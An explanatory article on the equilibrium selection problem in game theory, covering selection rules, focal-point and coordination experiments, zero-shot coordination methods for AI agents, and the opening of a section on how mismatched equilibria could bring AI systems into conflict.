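# The equilibrium selection problem as a source of conflict between AI systems

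## Games with several equilibria and the formal rules for choosing one

In game theory, the equilibrium selection problem is the question of which stable outcome, or equilibrium, players will reach, or ought to reach, when a game has more than one. John Nash defined the standard notion of equilibrium in 1950, and economists, political scientists and biologists have since applied it to markets, arms races and contests between animals. Many of these games have several equilibria, and players who each aim for a different one can all end up worse off than if they had settled on any of them. The problem matters for AI because firms and governments may hand bargaining and other strategic decisions to AI systems from different developers, and those systems may aim for different equilibria.

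In game theory, a game consists of a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player, counting everything the player cares about. In the games below, the players choose at the same time and cannot make binding agreements. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing between actions at random, for instance taking one with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. Game theorists assume that players try to maximise their average payoff.

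A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may randomise. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) gives an indirect argument for treating it as a guide to rational play. Suppose there is a correct theory of rational play, known to everyone, that recommends one strategy to each player. If the recommendations did not form a Nash equilibrium, some player would do better by ignoring the theory, so the theory would defeat itself. This argument assumes a single recommendation for each player. In a game with two equilibria, it gives no reason to expect either one, and a player who knows only that her partner is rational does not know what her partner will do.

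An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome gives some player more without giving another player less. An equilibrium can be far from Pareto-optimal, because it only requires that no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

### Three games

The table gives the payoffs of three small games, with the first player's payoff before the second's.

| Game | Both take action A | First A, second B | First B, second A | Both take action B |
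|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (A = stag, B = hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Battle of the Sexes (A = Bach, B = Stravinsky) | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Chicken (A = yield, B = hold firm) | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The stag hunt goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Only the stag outcome is Pareto-optimal. In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. Going together to either concert is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves.

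Each game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each player randomises in the proportions that leave the other indifferent. In the stag hunt, a hunter is indifferent when the other hunts stag with probability 3/4, since the expected payoff from stag is then 4 × 3/4 = 3, the same as from hare. In Chicken, each driver holds firm one time in ten, so they crash in one game in a hundred and each gets an average payoff of −0.1. The mixed equilibrium of Battle of the Sexes matters more to the discussion below.

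Game theorists first tried to reduce the number of equilibria by adding requirements to Nash's definition, for example by excluding equilibria that rest on threats no rational player would carry out. These "refinements" rule out none of the pure equilibria in the table. A player who deviates alone from any of them strictly loses, and equilibria with that property pass all the tests that van Damme surveys. Choosing among them in the three games here requires a different kind of rule.

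### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

One obvious rule is to pick the equilibrium that payoff-dominates the others, meaning that it gives every player more. In the stag hunt, stag payoff-dominates hare because each player gets 4 rather than 3.

Hunting stag is risky because its payoff depends on the other hunter. It is the better choice only if the other hunts stag with probability above 3/4. Risk dominance accounts for this risk by comparing what players would lose by deviating alone from each equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses is risk-dominant. A hunter who abandons the stag equilibrium loses 4 − 3 = 1, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who abandons the hare equilibrium loses 3 − 0 = 3, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9, and hare is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is also the one with the higher expected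 payoff against a partner who chooses by tossing a coin, which here is 3 for hare and 2 for stag.

The equilibrium with the higher payoff is not always the intuitive choice. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, describe a bet that pays $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium, and it is better for both than declining. But accepting makes sense only for someone more than 90% confident that a stranger will accept too, and they suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking to the other person.

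A more theoretical argument also supports risk dominance. Suppose a sponsor pays each hunter a bonus of 3 whenever the other one hunts hare. The bonus does not depend on a hunter's own action, so whatever she believes about her partner, her reasons for choosing stag or hare are as strong as before. But joint hare-hunting now pays each hunter 6, while joint stag-hunting still pays 4, so payoff dominance now selects hare instead of stag. Risk dominance selects the same equilibrium as before, because a hunter who deviates alone from either equilibrium loses as much as she did without the bonus. Someone who thinks that a rational choice depends only on a player's own incentives and beliefs will find it hard to explain why the bonus should matter. Defenders of payoff dominance have to say that players may reason about what is good for them jointly, which is a substantive addition to the usual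 account of rationality.

### Harsanyi and Selten's theory

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten combined the two criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). They wanted a theory that selects exactly one equilibrium in every game, based only on the game's mathematical structure and not on history, culture or the names of the actions.

Harsanyi and Selten's procedure breaks a game into smaller parts, lists candidate equilibria and compares them, first by payoff dominance and then, if that does not decide between them, by risk dominance. For games larger than two players with two actions each, they define risk dominance using the tracing procedure, which models how two players who know that the answer is one of two equilibria reason their way to one of them.

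In the stag hunt, each hunter starts with some probability that the other will hunt stag, and an onlooker who has no idea what that probability is treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A hunter chooses stag only if the value is above 3/4, so the onlooker expects stag with probability 1/4. Both hunters adopt this forecast as their starting belief. The procedure then averages two payoffs for each choice: the payoff against the starting belief, with weight 1 − t, and the payoff against the other hunter's current plan, with weight t. At t = 0 only the starting belief counts, and hare is best because stag's expected payoff is 4 × 1/4 = 1. As t rises to 1, the other hunter's plan gets more weight, but that plan is also hare, so neither hunter has a reason to switch. The procedure therefore selects hare, as the product rule does. In larger games, the players' best choices can change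 as t rises, and risk dominance can be circular, with one equilibrium dominating a second, the second a third, and the third the first.

So risk dominance favours hare, and Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless chose stag, because they ranked payoff dominance higher. van Damme finds their arguments for this ranking less than compelling and notes that they conceded as much in the book's postscript. The objection that moved them came from Robert Aumann, who asked whether the hunters could at least secure the stag by talking first. Aumann used slightly different payoffs: 9 each for the stag, nothing for hunting it alone, 7 each if both hunt hare, and 8 for a hare hunter whose partner goes after the stag. In that game a hunter gains if the other hunts stag, whatever she plans to do herself. She would therefore say "let's hunt stag" in either case, and the message carries no news about her plans. (In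 the version in the table a hare hunter gets 3 regardless and has nothing to gain from the lie, so the argument has less grip.)

Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, report that Aumann's argument convinced Harsanyi, one of the theory's two founders, to give up payoff dominance as a principle. Within seven years of the original theory, Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, replaced its procedure with a model that measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these measurements to derive a theoretical probability for each equilibrium, and selects the most probable one. The new model selects a different equilibrium in the original theory's best-known example.

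In Battle of the Sexes, payoff dominance does not select an equilibrium because the players rank the two pure equilibria in opposite order. Risk dominance does not select one either, because the products it compares are equal (3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 3 = 6), as they are in Chicken (9 and 9). If only mathematical structure should count, neither concert can be the solution. Swapping the players and the names of the concerts leaves the game unchanged, so it must also leave the solution unchanged, but it turns "both go to Bach" into "both go to Stravinsky". Only the mixed equilibrium stays the same under this swap.

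In that equilibrium each player goes to their own favourite with probability 3/5. They meet at Bach with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25, and at Stravinsky with the same probability, which leaves a 52% chance that they miss each other. Two people who both know and follow a theory of perfectly rational play would thus fail to meet more often than not. Each earns 1.2 on average, whereas either pure equilibrium would give even the less favoured player 2.

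The recommendation is also sensitive to small changes in the payoffs. If the first player's payoff for a shared evening of Bach rises from 3 to 3.1, the products become 6.2 and 6, and the solution changes from mutual randomising to Bach with certainty. Two players who accept the same theory but estimate the payoffs slightly differently could therefore derive opposite instructions.

Some theorists think context should count. Suppose the second player sees the first turn down a sure 2.5 to play the concert game. The second player can naturally infer that she expects to earn 3 by going to the Bach concert, and should therefore go there too. Harsanyi and Selten's theory rules out this inference. It gives the concert game the same solution whatever came before, and that solution is worth 1.2 to her, so the second player must conclude that turning down 2.5 was a mistake. Van Damme considers both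 positions coherent and shows that no theory can hold both.

### Global games

Harsanyi and Selten had to assume a starting belief. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme instead derived the choice of equilibrium from ordinary individual rationality by having each player observe the payoffs with a small error. The players then face a range of possible games, and how they act in one depends on how they would act in games with similar payoffs.

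In another version of the stag hunt, hare is worth x, which may be any number in a wide range. Whatever the other hunter does, stag is the better choice if x is below 0, and hare is the better choice if x is above 4. If x is between 0 and 4 and both hunters know it exactly, there are two equilibria. Now suppose each hunter instead gets a private reading of x that may be off by up to 0.1.

- A hunter who reads more than 4 hunts hare. Her best estimate of what hare is worth exceeds the most that stag can pay.
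- A hunter who reads 3.9 can use this fact. There is a one-in-eight chance that the other hunter's reading is above 4 and that he will hunt hare. Stag therefore pays her at most 4 × 7/8 = 3.5 on average, less than 3.9, so she hunts hare as well.
- Both hunters can work this out, so hare is now settled for every reading above 3.9, and the same step applies again from there.

The process continues downwards until the cutoff reaches 2. Suppose we know that hunters choose hare at all readings above some cutoff. A hunter whose reading is exactly at the cutoff thinks the other's reading is as likely as not to be higher, so stag pays her at most 4 × 1/2 = 2. If the cutoff is above 2, hare is better for her, and the cutoff moves down further. The same reasoning applies upwards from readings below 0, where hunters are certain to choose stag, and it also stops at 2. The only remaining pattern of play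 is to hunt stag when the reading is below 2 and hare when it is above, so at x = 3 the hunters hunt hare.

The switch at 2 is also where risk dominance changes from stag to hare, because the deviation-loss products, (4 − x)² for stag and x² for hare, are equal there. The result does not depend on the size of the error. If x is 3 and the errors are one part in a million, both hunters know x almost perfectly and know that they would both do better hunting stag, but they still hunt hare because they lack common knowledge of x. Each knows that x is near 3, but her estimate of the other's reading is a little less precise, her estimate of his estimate of hers is less precise again, and a long enough chain of such estimates reaches values above 4.

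Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, extend the reasoning to large groups and point out that players can act on it without working through the whole chain. A player facing one opponent can assume that the opponent is equally likely to take either action, and a player facing many can assume that every proportion of them taking a given action is equally likely. The player then chooses the best action on that assumption. They apply the method to bank runs and currency crises, where depositors may all withdraw their money, or traders may all sell the currency, even though they would all gain by not doing so.

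The result depends on the kind of error. In a counterexample from van Damme and Carlsson, hare is known to be worth 3, but each hunter independently has a small chance of finding an exceptionally good hare and leaving. If a hunter expects the other to stay with the stag unless this happens, hunting stag earns, on average, 4 times the probability that the other stays. This is at least 3 as long as the chance of a distraction is no more than one in four. Stag-hunting therefore remains an equilibrium, as does hare-hunting, and the uncertainty does not select between them. Public information can have a similar effect. According to Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, uniqueness depends on how precise the private readings are relative to any signal that all players see, and a market price, for example, can bring back several equilibria.

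Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz generalized the objection in 2007. They proved, roughly, that for any action a player could rationally take in a game with several equilibria, some tiny change in what players believe about each other's beliefs makes that action the only rational one. The errors in Carlsson and van Damme's model lead players to choose hare, but other errors just as small would lead them to choose stag. To use the method, an analyst has to know what kind of uncertainty the players have, and each player has to know that the other has the same kind.

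Theories that agree for two players can disagree for larger groups. If three hunters each get 4 when all of them go after the stag, and a stag hunter gets nothing otherwise, four theories that agree on x = 2 for two hunters give four different switching points. These points follow from formulas in van Damme and Carlsson.

| Theory | Hare takes over when x exceeds |
|---|---|
| Largest product of deviation losses (Güth) | 2 |
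| Risk dominance by the tracing procedure (Harsanyi and Selten) | about 1.53 |
| Global games (Carlsson and van Damme) | about 1.33 |
| Resistance to mixed play by the others (Güth and Kalkofen) | 1 |

If hare is worth 1.4, the first two theories in the table select stag and the other two select hare. Even the global-games method alone can give different answers. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner study games with any number of players and actions in which each player's incentive to choose a higher action grows as the others choose higher ones. They prove that a single outcome remains as the noise vanishes, but that outcome may depend on fine details of the noise.

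### Mistakes in a population

In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and independently Peyton Young, published models in which a population arrives at an equilibrium by playing the same game over and over, rather than by reasoning. Players usually choose whatever does best against recent play, but occasionally they make a mistake or try something else. Each equilibrium is a convention that the population can stay in for a long time. Theorists call a convention stochastically stable if the population spends most of its time there when mistakes are very rare.

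In the stag hunt, the outcome depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium. In a population of 100, stag is the best choice when more than 3/4 of the others hunt stag. If everyone hunts hare, about 75 people have to switch by mistake at about the same time before stag becomes worthwhile for the rest. If everyone hunts stag, about 25 mistakes are enough to tip the population to hare. When each person errs with a small probability ε, the chance of leaving hare is of the order of ε⁷⁵ and the chance of leaving stag is of the order of ε²⁵. As ε shrinks, escapes from hare become far rarer than escapes from stag, and the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare. This is the third method to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, and it does so without demanding assumptions about what the players know.

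The strength of this support depends on where the mistakes come from. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if mistake rates can differ between conventions, suitable rates can make any strict equilibrium the stable one. Suppose that people take more care when they have more to lose, so that stag hunters err at rate ε⁴ and hare hunters at rate ε. Leaving stag then has a probability of the order of ε¹⁰⁰, against ε⁷⁵ for leaving hare, so stag is the stable convention. Counting mistakes identifies the stable convention only if all mistakes are about equally likely, and nothing in the model implies that they are.

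The other weakness, as Glenn Ellison pointed out in 1993, is that the prediction can take too long to come true. If each of the 100 people errs once in a hundred rounds, 25 simultaneous mistakes occur less than once in 10²⁶ rounds. A population that starts with stag will keep hunting stag for any period of practical interest, so its history explains its behaviour better than the theory does. How soon the population switches to hare depends on who plays with whom. Ellison found that the switch is quick if people stand in a circle and play only with their two immediate neighbours. Two adjacent hare hunters then keep each other hunting hare. The next person on either side has one hare-hunting neighbour, so only half of her partners hunt stag, and she switches too, which spreads hare hunting around the circle.

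### The cost of narrowing down Nash equilibrium

All these proposals keep some Nash equilibria and discard others. A theorem from 1996 shows that any such rule must violate at least one of three properties that one might expect of a solution, meaning a rule that selects outcomes in each game. One-person rationality requires that in a game with a single player, the selected actions are those with the highest payoff. Non-emptiness requires that the rule select at least one outcome in every game. Consistency requires that if an outcome is selected and some players are committed to their strategies in it, the other players' strategies in that outcome are selected in the smaller game they face.

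Norde et al. (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, proved that a rule with all three of these properties must approve every Nash equilibrium of every game, so it cannot select among them. The result holds for finite games with mixed strategies and for a broad class of games with continuous choices. The proof takes any equilibrium one might want to discard, such as hare in the stag hunt, and builds a larger game with extra players. This larger game has only one equilibrium, and it reduces to the original game once the extra players have committed themselves. The rule must approve the larger game's only equilibrium, so by consistency it must also approve hare in the original game. The same construction works for stag.

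Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, cite this theorem when they call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem". The theorem alone does not show that the problem is unsolvable. A defender of Harsanyi and Selten can give up consistency by arguing that a three-player game in which one player is certain to act in a given way is still a different situation from a two-player game, and nothing in the mathematics rules this out. But the other players must also be persuaded, because a selection rule helps a player only if her partner follows the same one. Several well-developed rules now exist, each supported by respectable arguments, and they select different equilibria in the same game.

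## Coordination through salience, shared reasoning and talk

People often coordinate without any selection rule, even in symmetric games where the formal theories offer nothing better than choosing at random. The economist Thomas Schelling collected examples in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to name heads or tails, where they would win only if an unseen partner named the same side. Of his 42 respondents, 36 chose heads, so two of them paired at random would have matched about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for players who randomise. He also asked where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

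### Focal points

Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, meaning an equilibrium that players converge on because it stands out to them all. It stands out because of something other than the payoffs. Swapping the names of heads and tails leaves the payoff table of the coin game unchanged, so nothing in the table can favour heads. Harsanyi and Selten deliberately excluded information from outside the payoffs. Players need a shared background to use such information. Schelling's respondents, for example, mostly lived in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central.

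A focal point may differ from the first thing that comes to each player's mind. In an experiment that Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published in 1994, about a third of the people who had to name any flower wrote "rose". Two thirds of those who had to name the same flower as a partner did so, because they were looking for the answer that others would also look for.

In all these examples the players don't care which match they reach. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested what happens when they care a little. Pairs of strangers chose between the labels X and Y and earned money only if they matched. In one version a match paid each player $5. In the others, a match on X paid the second player slightly or substantially more than the first, and a match on Y did the reverse. The table's last column gives the chance that a randomly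 drawn pair would match.

| Payoffs for matching on X / on Y | First players choosing X | Second players choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 / $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 / $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 / $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 / $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Even a difference of ten cents pushed the match rate below what coin-tossing would achieve. Most players in both roles chose the option their partner preferred (second row), so they failed to match. When the difference was a dollar or more, most players chose their own favourite, which also led to mismatches.

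The problem persisted with a more familiar label. In a hypothetical version, whose instructions are in the paper's web appendix, people imagined that they and a University of Chicago student each had to pick one of two Chicago skyscrapers. About 90% chose the Sears Tower, by far the more famous of the two, when the payoffs were equal, but only about 60% did when the payoffs were $100 and $101.

Crawford and colleagues explain the reversal between ten cents and a dollar with a "level-k" model, in which people reason only a step or two ahead. Suppose a player thinks her partner will choose his own favourite with probability p. Joining him earns her 5p, and holding out for her own favourite earns 5.1(1 − p) in the ten-cent version, so joining him is better if p is above 0.505. In the one-dollar version the threshold rises to 0.545. If players expect their partners to lean only slightly towards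 their own favourites, with p between those two values, they give way when the difference is ten cents and hold out when it is a dollar.

### Team reasoning

People do use focal points to coordinate, but it is not obvious why a rational player should. A player who asks "what should I do?" first has to predict what her partner will do, and he has to predict what she will do. In the stag hunt, she can conclude only that she should hunt stag if he hunts stag and hare if he hunts hare.

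Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed that people sometimes ask "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do?" A player who reasons this way compares the four outcomes as if she were choosing for both hunters, picks the best one, and does her part in it. Hunting stag together gives each hunter 4, more than either gets in any other outcome, so she chooses stag without first predicting what her partner will do. A defender of payoff dominance needs to add this kind of reasoning to individual rationality.

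The main objection is that the theory presupposes a group. The payoffs already include everything each player cares about, including any concern for the other, so a further reason to think as "we" has to come from outside them. Bacharach treated group identification as a matter of psychology. He held that some situations lead people to see themselves as members of a group and others do not, and that rationality does not require it. He also allowed for players who identify with the group but doubt that their partner does. Suppose each hunter thinks as a team member with probability w and otherwise hunts hare. If team members hunt stag, the two hunters together earn 8 when both are team members, 3 when only one is, and 6 when neither is. Their expected total is 8w² − 6w + 6, which exceeds the 6 from joint hare-hunting only if w is above 3/4. This is the same threshold as for a hunter who reasons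 for herself alone. Team reasoning therefore replaces uncertainty about whether the partner will hunt stag with uncertainty about whether he thinks as part of a team.

In Battle of the Sexes, the team question has two equally good answers, because a shared evening is worth 5 in total at either concert. If one concert has a salient name, the team can plan to go to the one that stands out, which may be why labels work so well when payoffs are equal. Unequal payoffs seem to disrupt this reasoning. In *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made people more likely to coordinate on the salient label when payoffs were equal. When payoffs were unequal, higher stakes made no difference, and people matched about as often as they would in the mixed equilibrium.

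### How often people reach the better equilibrium

Large groups of people do not reliably reach the equilibrium that is best for everyone, as they would if they reliably reasoned as a team. In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment on the minimum-effort game, which extends the stag hunt to many players and seven levels of effort. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. Someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned $0.10.

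Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds and learned the lowest number chosen in their group after each round. In the first round, 31% of players chose 7 and 2% chose 1. From the fourth round on, the lowest number was 1 in every group, and in the last round 72% of players chose 1. Group size explains much of this. Even if each of 14 other players independently chose 7 with probability 0.95, all 14 would choose 7 less than half the time. When the same two people played each other repeatedly, most pairs settled on 7.

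*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier experiments on the two-player stag hunt. The 970 participants changed partners between rounds and could not talk. Three of the experiments used games equivalent to the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. In these three, 60% of players hunted stag in the first round and 56% in the eighth, though by then the rate ranged from 0% in some sessions to 100% in others.

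Dal Bó and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which people played 16 stag hunts side by side for 15 rounds. Joint stag-hunting always paid 90 and joint hare-hunting 60, while the payoffs for a mismatch varied between games. Averaged over the games, 61% chose stag at first and 51% at the end. The best predictor of stag-hunting was how likely the partner had to be to hunt hare before hare became the better choice. Stag-hunting rose from 84% to 97% in the game where this threshold was highest (0.77) and fell from 40% to 9% in the game where it was lowest (0.09).

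Neither of Harsanyi and Selten's two criteria fits these results. Payoff dominance predicts stag in all 16 games. Risk dominance predicts a switch when the limit passes one half. Stag was more common above that point, but in one game just above it, one session ended with more than 90% choosing stag and another with less than 20%. People who played only one of the games, instead of all 16 at once, chose stag much more often. Attitudes to risk apparently did not matter, since a payment scheme designed to neutralise them left behaviour unchanged.

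Some of the variation is between people. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that people who choose stag in a one-off game are also more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games.

### Cheap talk

The obvious remedy is to let the players talk. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind no one. Joseph Farrell argued in the late 1980s that cheap talk can still be credible if it is self-committing, meaning that the speaker would want to do what she announced if the listener believed her. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing because a listener who believes it will hunt stag, which makes stag the speaker's best choice too.

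Aumann's 1990 objection implies that this test is too weak, since a hare hunter in his version of the game would also announce stag. A message carries information only if it is also self-signalling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In Battle of the Sexes, "I'm going to the Bach concert" passes both tests, because a speaker who was secretly going to Stravinsky would not want her partner to go to Bach. If both players speak, however, they may honestly announce different concerts.

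Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross tested both games and published the results for Battle of the Sexes in 1989 and for the stag hunt in 1992. Players announced an intended action before choosing, but the announcements were not binding.

| Game and outcome | No messages | One player sends a message | Both send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes: the players match | under 50% | about 95% | about 55% |
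| Stag hunt: both hunt stag (second half of the session) | 0% | 53% | 91% |

In Battle of the Sexes, communication works better when only one player sends a message. The speaker names her favourite outcome and the listener gives in. In this experiment, she earned 600 points and he earned 200. When both speak at once, each tends to name their own favourite, so they still disagree about which outcome to choose. Three rounds of simultaneous messages raised the match rate only to about 63%. In the stag hunt, the players agree on the best outcome but need reassurance. Messages from both players work better there, because after a one-way message the speaker still doesn't know whether the listener believed her.

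The stag hunt result does not refute Aumann's argument, because players who chose hare in that experiment earned 800 points whatever their partner did, so they had nothing to gain by lying. Experiments with payoffs closer to Aumann's have given mixed results. Gary Charness found in 2000 that announcements still brought most pairs to the better equilibrium, while Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton found in 2001 that messages helped much less when players had a reason to mislead.

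### Machines trained apart

AI researchers ran into the same problem when they began to pair agents that had learned separately. In zero-shot coordination, as they call the task, two independently trained agents must work together at their first meeting, without a chance to adapt. The usual test is cross-play, in which researchers pair agents from different training runs and compare their score with the score in self-play, where each agent plays with the partner it trained with.

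Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrated the difficulty in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

In self-play training, one learning program controls both players and gradually repeats choices that have earned rewards. Suppose that early on the two players match on the third lever slightly more often than on the others. The program then pulls that lever more often, which makes matching on it more likely, until both players always pull it and earn 1. Another run with different random numbers may end on the seventh lever. Both runs earn the full reward in training, but an agent from one earns nothing when paired with an agent from the other. Across many runs, agents paired this way match about one time in nine and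 earn an average of 0.11.

Other-play changes the training so that arbitrary choices stop paying:

- Before each practice game, the program shuffles the labels of the nine equal levers separately for each player.
- A player that always pulls "lever 3" now has a partner whose "lever 3" may be any of the nine. They match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.
- The 0.9 lever has no twin, so the shuffling leaves it alone. Two players who pull it match every time and earn 0.9.
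- The program learns to repeat what pays, and every training run ends on the 0.9 lever.

Each of the nine other matches would give both players a higher payoff, but nothing distinguishes them. Other-play in effect turns Harsanyi and Selten's principle that names should not count into a training method. The method requires the designer to know in advance which labels are interchangeable.

Hu and colleagues tried the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Out of a maximum of 25, strong agents trained by self-play scored 23.97 with their own partners but only 2.52 in cross-play, because they had developed private codes. For example, one agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second.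 Shuffling the colours during training raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and adding a training task in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable raised it to 22.07.

Other-play also did better with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

### Ties that relabelling leaves in place

Other-play can leave several equally good strategies that don't work together. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues showed this in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), using a game with two identical levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. They can only guess in round one, but they see each other's choice before round two. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their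 choice or both switching. Each strategy earns 0.5 on average, and neither depends on how the levers are labelled, so other-play may learn either. If one player repeats and the other switches, a match in round one leads to a mismatch in round two, and the average falls to −0.5.

Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by having every developer rank the tied strategies with the same randomly generated scoring function. This is optimal in theory, but it defeats the purpose, because developers who can agree on an arbitrary scoring function could have agreed on a lever. "Repeat what worked" does seem the more natural choice, but that is a judgement about salience, which cannot be derived from the rewards.

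Another method removes many ties by keeping agents unpredictable while they learn. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) adds a large bonus for random behaviour during training, then has the finished agents always take their most probable action. A private code helps only if the partner follows it reliably, so it cannot develop among agents that still act partly at random. The paper proves that in an idealised setting, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same strategy. In two-player Hanabi, increasing the bonus raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, a record, while the self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. The method does not need a list of interchangeable labels.

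The randomness can also make agents too cautious. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off as a signal, give up some reward to show Bob the animal, or quit for a sure 1. Strangers have no agreed code for the light, so showing the animal is best. When showing it reduces the reward by 3, agents learn to do it and earn 7. When the reduction is 8, they would still earn 2 by showing it, but they learn to quit. During training, Alice cannot rely on Bob to guess correctly even after he has seen the animal, and this doubt favours the safe action, as it does in the stag hunt.

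In some games, players have nothing to coordinate on until play begins. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer et al., 2026) describes a game in which two agents must pick the same one of five interchangeable cards after seven preparatory steps. Because the cards are interchangeable, other-play stays at the chance rate of one in five, and the randomness bonus does no better in cross-play. The paper's method, MATE, gives each agent a map of where its partner is looking and trains it to direct its own attention to the objects its partner will attend to. The two agents gradually converge on one card, and agents from separate runs match 82% of the time. People do something similar when they follow each other's gaze. MATE works only if both developers build in the same channel for sharing attention, and so far its inventors have tested it only between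 AI agents.

In most of these experiments, the "strangers" were trained with the same code and different random seeds, whereas agents from different developers may differ much more. One response is to train an agent to adapt to whatever convention its partner uses. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) did this by relabelling the habits of the agent's training partners, so that a few partners could stand in for many. This raised Hanabi scores with unfamiliar partners by up to 17%, but an agent that adapts needs time to observe its partner.

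### A driving test

There may be no such time on the road. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which two cars on a two-lane road, each controlled by a language model, have to let an ambulance pass from behind. One model was a copy of GPT-3.5 trained on US rules, under which drivers pull over to the right. The other was a copy trained on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A separate vision model described the scene to both, and each then chose a move such as changing lanes or keeping its speed. The cars blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 when neither copy had the special training.

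The experimenters created the clash on purpose and used models that are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such clashes would arise in practice. They do show how much damage a clash can do when both drivers want the same thing and each follows a sensible rule. The untrained copies probably did well because they shared the same habits, which systems from different developers may not.

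The two cars also had no way to talk. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to solve many problems of this kind. When agents have identical goals, one can announce its move and the others can follow, because none of them has a reason to lie or disobey. Hammond and colleagues expect failures to persist where decisions must be made in a split second, where sending messages takes too many resources, or where agents don't realise they need to coordinate.

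## How disagreement over equilibria could lead AI systems into conflict

The two cars in the driving test had the same goal, but a similar failure between agents with different goals can lead to a lawsuit, a trade war or an armed conflict. In the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, first posted in 2019, Clifton (2020) asked how to prevent catastrophic failures of this kind among AI systems powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

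The agenda draws on a puzzle about war. Fighting destroys lives and resources, so two rational states should both do better by agreeing in advance to roughly the outcome they would reach by fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three explanations of why they might fight anyway. They may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement, they may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may both want something they cannot divide.

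Clifton gives little weight to indivisibility, because a lottery can divide almost anything. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 10 to each. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 2. Fighting gives them 4 and 2 on average, while drawing lots at the same odds gives them 6 and 4.

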